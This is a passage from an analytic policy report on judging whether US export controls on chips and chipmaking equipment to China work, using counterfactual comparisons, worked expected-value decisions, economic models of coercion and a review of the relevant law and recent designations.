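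Taken literally, the comparison would mean that the controls increased research spending by about a third, since 1.68 is 32% more than 1.27. A better counterfactual is what the affected companies would have spent in the same boom with full access to China. If their research spending would have grown by 80%, the controls reduced it by 7%. If it would have grown by 60%, the controls increased it by 5%. We can't tell from the review which of these is right.

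The 2019 figures are not affected by the AI boom, and they show no sign of harm. But with only 30 companies, a moderate effect would be hard to detect. Schumacher also chose the companies from the September 2024 index, so the sample would miss any company that had dropped out of the index because the controls damaged it so badly.

Two studies of actual outcomes do find harm. Liu, Ruan and Zheng report that American suppliers' innovation, measured by patents, fell after BIS designated their customers. Cao and colleagues find that restrictions in a technology field reduced patenting by American companies that had worked with Chinese inventors. Those companies may have lost collaborators rather than money, and neither ITIF's model nor a review of research budgets would measure that loss.

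The boom may also have temporarily reduced the controls' actual cost to firms. A company that can make 100 chips and has orders for 120 from outside China loses no sales when it can't sell to China. If those orders later fall to 70 and Chinese customers would have bought the other 30, the same control costs the company 30% of the sales it could have made. The lack of visible harm since 2022 is therefore a poor guide to what the controls would cost in a slump.

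Even in a boom, a company can lose sales of products it designed for China, because other customers may not want them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a report that export restrictions would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter. Nvidia's revenue in that quarter, which ended in July 2025, was still $46.7 billion, 56% more than a year earlier. Growth like that would hide a large loss in a comparison between Nvidia and a maker of car chips. A fairer comparison would be between AI chip and equipment companies that relied heavily on China before October 2022 and those that didn't, but there are few of either.

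## When should the evidence lead a government to keep, change or drop a control?

A control is worth keeping when the chance that it works, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the control's cost. New evidence should change the decision only if it shifts the estimate of that chance enough, and most studies of export controls are too weak to do that alone. American law requires officials to consider whether controls work, but not to compare the results with what would have happened without them.

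### A worked decision

Suppose that keeping a control will cost a country $8 billion, mostly in lost sales. If the control truly delays a rival, the delay is worth $20 billion. If it doesn't, the country gets nothing for its money. The rule is then:

keep the control if: chance that it works × $20 billion > $8 billion

The control breaks even at a 40% chance. Officials initially put the chance at 50%, so they expect a benefit of $10 billion and keep the control.

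Economists then study the control and find no effect, but such studies can miss a real one. Suppose they find no effect for 50% of controls that work and 80% of controls that don't. Out of 200 controls, half of which work, they would find no effect for 50 that work and 80 that don't. Only 50 of those 130 controls work, so the chance that this one works falls to 38%. The expected benefit is now $7.7 billion, and the officials should drop the control.

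A weaker kind of study finds no effect 70% of the time when a control works and 80% of the time when it doesn't. If it finds no effect, the chance that the control works falls only from 50% to 47% (70 out of 150). The expected benefit is then $9.3 billion, which is enough to justify keeping the control.

| | Stronger study | Weaker study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the control works, if the study finds no effect | 38% (drop) | 47% (keep) |
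| Chance that the control works, if the study finds an effect | 71% (keep) | 60% (keep) |

The weaker study has no value for this decision, because officials would keep the control whatever it found. The stronger study is worth about $200 million, because it has a 65% chance of saving them from an expected loss of $300 million.

### How much should a null result count?

The chance would fall below 40% only if four of the weaker studies all found no effect, and that assumes the studies are independent. Several studies of designated firms draw on the same few dozen companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, so four of them may provide little more evidence than one.

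A null result can be strong evidence against a large effect but almost no evidence for or against a small one. For example, Hayakawa and Yang's result for designated firms' income makes a 30% loss unlikely but is quite compatible with a 5% loss. Officials therefore need to decide how large an effect would justify the control before they ask whether a study has ruled it out.

Positive findings can be just as weak if they measure the wrong outcome. Suppose a designated firm loses sales in 90% of cases where the designation delays the rival country, and in 70% of cases where it doesn't because other firms take over the orders. If the chance of a national delay was initially put at 50%, learning that the firm lost sales raises it only to 56%.

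Some evidence should not change anyone's view of whether a control works. Writing for CEPA during the Biden administration, Matthew Eitel described how China and the United States drew opposite conclusions from new Huawei phones with advanced Chinese-made chips. Beijing saw proof that China was out-innovating the controls, while Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the controls were working because the chip was "years behind" American ones. If such a phone was equally likely to appear whether or not the controls had slowed China, both were wrong to treat it as evidence.

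### Putting a price on security

In the example, the decision depends more on the $20 billion value assigned to the delay than on any of the studies, and nobody knows how to measure that value for a real control. If the delay is worth only $10 billion, the control needs an 80% chance of working, and officials should drop it without waiting for a study. If the delay is worth $50 billion, a 16% chance is enough, and officials should keep the control even if the stronger study finds no effect.

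They can at least work backwards to how much the delay would have to be worth. At a 38% chance, keeping the control makes sense only if the delay is worth about $21 billion or more. Officials who keep it are implicitly claiming that the delay is worth that much, and Congress could ask them to justify this. A specific claim such as "this keeps a rival's air defence system a year behind" is easier to debate than a general appeal to national security.

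The $8 billion is also hard to estimate, because it should include only the costs that dropping the control would save. If Chinese customers have switched suppliers for good, half of the lost sales may never return. Dropping the control would then save $4 billion, and a 20% chance of success would be enough to justify keeping it, even if introducing it was a mistake.

The example also assumes that a failed control does nothing. Controls may instead speed up the rival's progress by giving its own suppliers a protected market. If that would cost the country $5 billion, the break-even chance of success rises from 40% to 52%, and officials who start with an estimate of 50% should drop the control.

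### Choosing a remedy

A government can also redesign a failing control, so its decision should depend on why the control is failing. Suppose the chance has fallen to 38% because the rival is renting the restricted chips abroad, and that a redesigned rule would raise it to 55% for an extra $1 billion. The redesigned control would have an expected benefit of $11 billion and cost $9 billion in total, so it would be better than either keeping the old rule or abolishing it.

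**Foreign suppliers fill the gap.** The government then needs those suppliers' governments to join in, and a control that only some supplier countries adopt may achieve very little. Suppose Chinese chipmakers buy 100 machines a year from America, Japan and the Netherlands, and that Japan could supply up to 80 and the Netherlands up to 50. If America alone stops selling, China still gets all 100. If Japan joins, China gets 50, and if the Netherlands joins as well, it gets none. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) similarly finds that a dominant country's economic power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input.

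Eitel notes that the US government took months to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar controls on chip equipment, which gave China time to stockpile. The Dutch and Japanese rules also lacked American-style restrictions on end uses and personnel. If allies won't join a control and their products are good enough to replace American ones, removing it at least lets American companies compete for the orders.

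When a rival finds a way around a control, redesigning it makes sense if the original was worth having. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule on remote access as a way to protect existing restrictions. But a redesign also adds costs, and Morrison Foerster expects some of the rule's less anticipated provisions to have major implications for a broad set of industries. Officials should compare those added costs with the further delay the redesign causes the rival, rather than with everything the controls achieve together.

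When domestic suppliers start to catch up, the government has to judge how much longer the control will be useful. If a control costs $2 billion a year and its benefit starts at $5 billion a year but falls by $1 billion annually as the rival's own machines improve, the benefit exceeds the cost for three years, equals it in the fourth and is smaller from the fifth. An evaluation in year two would therefore support keeping the control, while one in year six would support dropping it.

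Removing a control won't necessarily lead Chinese chipmakers to switch back to foreign machines, because Beijing may keep telling them to buy Chinese ones. Officials should therefore estimate how many sales would return, rather than use the number lost because of the control.

### Can a control pay even if it hurts the economy that imposes it?

Economists have worked out two ways in which it can. One involves shifting production, and the other involves influence over foreign governments and companies.

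*Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) studies policies that lower foreign productivity, which it calls sabotage. In its basic model, each good comes from whichever of two countries can make it more cheaply. Suppose Americans spend 1% of their income on an imported chip that costs $100 and would cost $115 to make at home.

A mild control raises the foreign cost to $110. Americans still import the chip but pay more, which lowers their real income by about 0.1%. A severe control stops foreign production, so production moves to America and the chip costs $115. The higher price lowers Americans' real income by about 0.14%, but the move raises demand for American workers and reduces it for foreign workers. American wages therefore rise relative to foreign wages, and other imports become cheaper for Americans. If those imports make up 10% of spending and become 2%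 cheaper, Americans gain 0.2%, which is more than the 0.14% they lose on the chip.

Unlike a small tariff, which can help, a small act of sabotage is worse than none in this model. The gain from stopping foreign production also depends on the difference in production costs. If the chip cost $200 to make in America, doing so would reduce income by about 0.7%.

Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman then apply a fuller version to the chip industry, using American import shares and estimates of how readily buyers switch between suppliers. Partial sabotage lowers American real income, while complete sabotage raises it. But if trade responds strongly to cost differences, Americans gain less from even a large amount of sabotage than from a small improvement in foreign technology.

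This falls short of justifying the actual controls. The model has only one foreign country, so any production that country loses must move to America. In practice, much of what China lost might go to Taiwan or South Korea. Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman put China's share of the world chip market at 22%, so even destroying its whole industry might count as partial sabotage. They also leave out retaliation and learning from experience. Because labour is the model's only input, it omits American equipment makers' loss of Chinese customers, which is one of the main costs of the real controls.

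The argument from influence doesn't require production to move. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines power as the ability to make someone take a costly action they would otherwise avoid. A target gives in if the threatened punishment would cost it more than complying. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker would lose $10 billion without American machines and $6 billion by ending its work for the army. It should end the work, unless a substitute machine cuts the loss from going without American ones to $4 billion, in which case the chipmaker should refuse.

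A successful threat costs American suppliers nothing, because they keep their customer. Carrying out a threat at a loss may also be worthwhile if it makes the next one more believable. But Clayton and colleagues point out that targets who expect threats prepare for them, for example by making more of the input at home. This leaves the threatening country with less power later. In their 2026 paper, they show that a dominant country can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries are then more willing to depend on it.

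Both theories support controls on things that nobody else can supply, though for different reasons. They also give reasons to avoid weak controls and frequent threats. Neither gives officials a figure to replace the $20 billion, and Clayton and colleagues say that the field still needs credible causal evidence on what economic threats achieve.

### The cases for tightening, narrowing and dropping controls

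Supporters of tighter controls say the existing ones have had too many loopholes to work. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said of the remote-access rule that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". In Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, published in June 2026, Philip Luck of CSIS compared the Entity List to a game of whack-a-mole, because new front companies keep appearing and the United States has to keep designating them. On this view, smuggled chips and rented data centres are reasons to extend the rules, and a lead in AI is worth the lost sales.

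The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, would go much further. It would ban sales of key chipmaking equipment to China and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching restrictions. If they refused, the United States would extend its own rules to their companies.

The argument for tightening controls is reasonable when supporters can point to a particular gap and estimate what closing it would do. It cannot be tested if they treat every success as proof that controls work and every failure as proof that more are needed. Supporters should be able to say what result would change their minds.

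Advocates of narrower controls want to keep the ones most likely to work. CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020) argues that the United States designed its system when it dominated world technology, and that the US share of global research spending fell from 69% in 1960 to 28% in 2018. It recommends working with allies in most cases, and using controls only if the target has no other workable way to get the technology. It would still allow controls on particular uses, such as human rights abuses.

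CNAS cites satellites as a warning about export controls. The American share of the world satellite market fell from about 75% before stricter export rules in 1998 to less than half by 2012. In a Commerce Department survey of nearly 1,000 organisations, 35% said they lost sales of space products or services between 2009 and 2012 because of the rules. These figures don't show how much of the market the United States would have lost anyway as other countries' space industries grew. The CNAS report also predates the October 2022 rules, some of which target the sort of hard-to-replace technology that it recommends controlling.

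The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the MATCH Act. It says that the controls cost American companies money they need for research while giving Chinese equipment makers a captive market, and that the chance to change China's course has probably passed. America sold China only about $2 billion of chipmaking equipment directly in 2025, the least since 2017, while Japan and the Netherlands were China's main foreign suppliers. China accounted for 29% of sales at ASML that year and more than 40% at Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. The threat of such losses could turn allies against the policy. The institute also says that Micron, an American memory maker that competes with the bill's main targets, helped drive the legislation.

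The institute's warning about allies is stronger than its evidence that the controls have failed. That evidence includes the narrow gap between Chinese and American AI models, which is weak evidence either way. The institute also says that the memory maker CXMT joined the Entity List in 2025 and kept growing. But according to Reuters, officials had approved CXMT for the list and still had not added it by June 2026. If so, its growth is not evidence of how being listed affects a company. The institute may be thinking of the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which did include CXMT.

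The R Street Institute argues only against new export controls. But if its account is right, many existing controls should be dropped too, unless the costs can no longer be recovered.

### What American law asks for

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind these controls, officials should use them only after fully considering the effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary. The Act states that controls one country imposes alone on widely available goods tend to be less effective. It also calls for continuing evaluation of how controls affect American technological leadership.

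The law requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing foreign availability, which means that a foreign product is comparable in quality and available in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. Companies can ask for an assessment of products controlled on national security grounds. Even if the department finds foreign availability, the president can keep the control for security reasons.

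This test would catch the clearest failures. For example, CNAS reports that in 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, judged American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China ineffective. European and Japanese companies were still selling China machines less than two generations behind the best available. But the test considers only what a buyer could get, so it can miss a control's effects. A company may buy a comparable machine abroad and still lose two years rebuilding its production line around it. The test also doesn't cover computing that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

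When officials control "emerging and foundational" technologies, they must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect American development of it, and whether the control would limit its spread. Commerce must report to Congress every year on how the controls have addressed security threats and affected American scientific leadership.

None of these duties amounts to a proper evaluation, because officials can meet them without naming a comparison group or giving a margin of error. GAO audits provide an outside check, but they often focus on how an agency carries out its rules. A December 2024 audit, for instance, examined how Commerce had implemented the advanced chip controls and dealt with companies' compliance problems. Officials can use such an audit to find out whether a control is badly run, but they can't assume that a control affects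 China's capabilities because it is run well.

The law also exempts export control rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. When BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in November 2026, it classed the extension as not significant, didn't consider the public comments it had already received, and prepared no analysis of the effect on small businesses. Acting quickly is useful when advance warning would let buyers stockpile, but the need for speed is a weaker reason to skip the analysis afterwards.

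Designations have no general expiry date, and nobody has to show that keeping a firm on the list still achieves anything. A designated firm can ask BIS to remove it, but has to show that it deserves removal. BIS estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours. Outsiders can't easily check whether a designation still achieves anything, because the law generally keeps licence applications confidential.

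### Setting the test before seeing the results

BIS could plan an evaluation when it writes a control, before anyone knows whether the results will favor the control. The plan should state the control's purpose, the main measure, the comparison group, the review dates and how officials will respond to each result.

For a hypothetical control on memory-chip testing machines, intended to limit China's output of advanced memory, the main measure would be the testing capacity available to Chinese memory makers, whatever its source. BIS could compare the controlled machines with similar ones it considered restricting but left out, as researchers did with the product categories dropped from the 2007 rule. BIS would collect figures from two years before the control and review the results two years after it.

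| Result after two years | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| Capacity at least 30% below the counterfactual | Keep the control and review it again in two years |
| Less than 30% below, mainly because allied suppliers sold more | Negotiate for six months, then remove the control if they won't join |
| Less than 30% below, mainly because of routing | Redesign the rule if the expected benefit exceeds the extra cost |
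| Less than 30% below, mainly because of Chinese machines | Review every year and remove the control once its yearly cost exceeds its benefit |
| Margin of error includes both no effect and a 30% fall | Treat as inconclusive and collect better data |

The last row keeps officials from treating a weak study as proof that a control has failed. They should also set a date by which they will decide even if the results are still inconclusive. Otherwise, the control could stay in place for decades just because the results are inconclusive.

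Before they begin, researchers should work out whether the study could detect an effect of the size that matters. For two groups of firms, a rough formula is:

margin of error = 2 × spread in growth rates × √(1/designated firms + 1/comparison firms)

If a study compares two groups of 50 firms, and growth over two years typically varies by 50 percentage points between firms, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 20 points either way. The study would probably detect a loss of 44% but would usually miss one of 8%. If an 8% loss is enough to justify the control, officials need a study with more firms or a better measure.

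If BIS published the whole plan, a Chinese company that knew the 30% threshold might hide capacity to make the control look effective and avoid a stricter one, or exaggerate its capacity to make the control look futile. BIS could instead give the thresholds confidentially to GAO and the relevant congressional committees, then publish them with the results. That would still stop officials from changing the test after seeing bad results.

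Officials could also measure the effects of designations by randomizing their order. If they approve 60 equally urgent cases but can investigate and publish only 30 in the first year, they could choose the first 30 by lottery. The other 30 would be a good comparison group for that year. Officials would have to exempt more urgent cases from the lottery, such as a company about to receive missile parts, so the results would apply only to the rest.

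### The designations that BIS withheld

The Trump administration may have accidentally created a rougher version of this experiment. Reuters reported that the committee responsible for the Entity List approved adding more than 100 companies in 2025, including CXMT and the AI company DeepSeek, but that Commerce had not published their designations by June 2026. At least 75 were Chinese organisations in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI. Several of Reuters' sources said the head of BIS had avoided designating Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

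These companies are an attractive comparison group because the same committee approved both their designations and those that took effect, so officials had grounds for concern about both groups. If officials delayed the designations because of trade talks, the delay had little to do with how fast each company was growing.

Suppose average revenue over two years goes from 100 to 85 at recently designated firms, to 110 at firms whose designation was withheld, and to 130 at ordinary firms in the same industries. The designated firms' revenue is then 35% lower than that of ordinary firms and 23% lower than that of firms whose designation was withheld. The smaller figure could be closer to the true effect of designation, because companies that attract suspicion may grow more slowly even without being designated.

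The estimate could also be too small. Suppliers and customers may already be avoiding companies that they expect BIS to designate, and press reports have made this easier to do with CXMT and DeepSeek. The withheld companies may also be stockpiling parts or looking for Chinese suppliers. If the threat of designation has cost them 10% of their revenue, the comparison leaves out that loss.

A larger problem is that Commerce may have been more likely to withhold some kinds of firms than others. It had most reason to withhold firms whose listing would anger Beijing most, and these are likely to be large or politically important companies with better access to state money. The withheld group also comes from a single year and includes many AI and chip firms, while earlier rounds covered a wider range of industries. Comparing each withheld firm with designated firms of similar size, industry and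 approval date would help, but few firms could be matched this way.

Like other studies of designation, this one couldn't show what the item controls do. Most of the names are secret, so outside researchers can't run it. Officials could run it, or give approved researchers access to the committee's decisions and dates. They should act soon, because each later designation moves a firm out of the comparison group.

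Luck told Reuters that the pause was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. Some of the companies whose listing was paused had reportedly supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. One source said that listing such little-known firms matters most to American sellers, who may not know what their customer does. Getting good evaluation data does not justify leaving such a company off the list.

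### Controls as bargaining chips

Governments also ease controls to win concessions on other goods. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 in exchange for China suspending the worldwide export controls on rare earths that it had announced in October. Arms makers, car companies and chipmakers need these minerals.

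The decision rule can include such a trade. At a 50% chance of success, the control in the earlier example is worth $2 billion after its costs. If the rival offers a concession worth $5 billion for dropping it, the government should accept, even though the control would be worth keeping without the offer. Similarly, a control with a net loss of $0.3 billion may be worth holding for a few months if the government can then trade it for a concession worth $1 billion.

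The value of the concession, though, depends on what China would have done without the Affiliates Rule. China announced its rare-earth controls ten days after BIS issued the rule. If China was retaliating, the exchange only returned both countries to where they had been in September, and the United States gained nothing by issuing the rule and then giving it up. If China would have restricted rare earths anyway, the rule secured a valuable concession.

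Such a trade can also give away more than the other side asked for. According to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), the suspension applied to every country, although the White House presented it as part of an agreement with China. It therefore also benefited companies owned by designated firms elsewhere, including Russian ones, and a government weighing such a trade should count the value of restricting them.

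In November 2026 the United States and China both extended their suspensions by two months. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that China's extension covered tariffs, port fees, export controls on 16 American organisations and measures against another 11 companies. Short extensions preserve each side's leverage, but they also leave companies unsure which rules will apply in the spring and give Chinese buyers time and good reason to stockpile.

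Evidence on effectiveness still matters in a negotiation, because a rival won't concede much to remove a control that does it no harm. But the concessions it offers also depend on what it fears the control might do, and on what else the two governments want. Suspending a control in trade talks, or reviving it later, therefore doesn't show whether the control worked.
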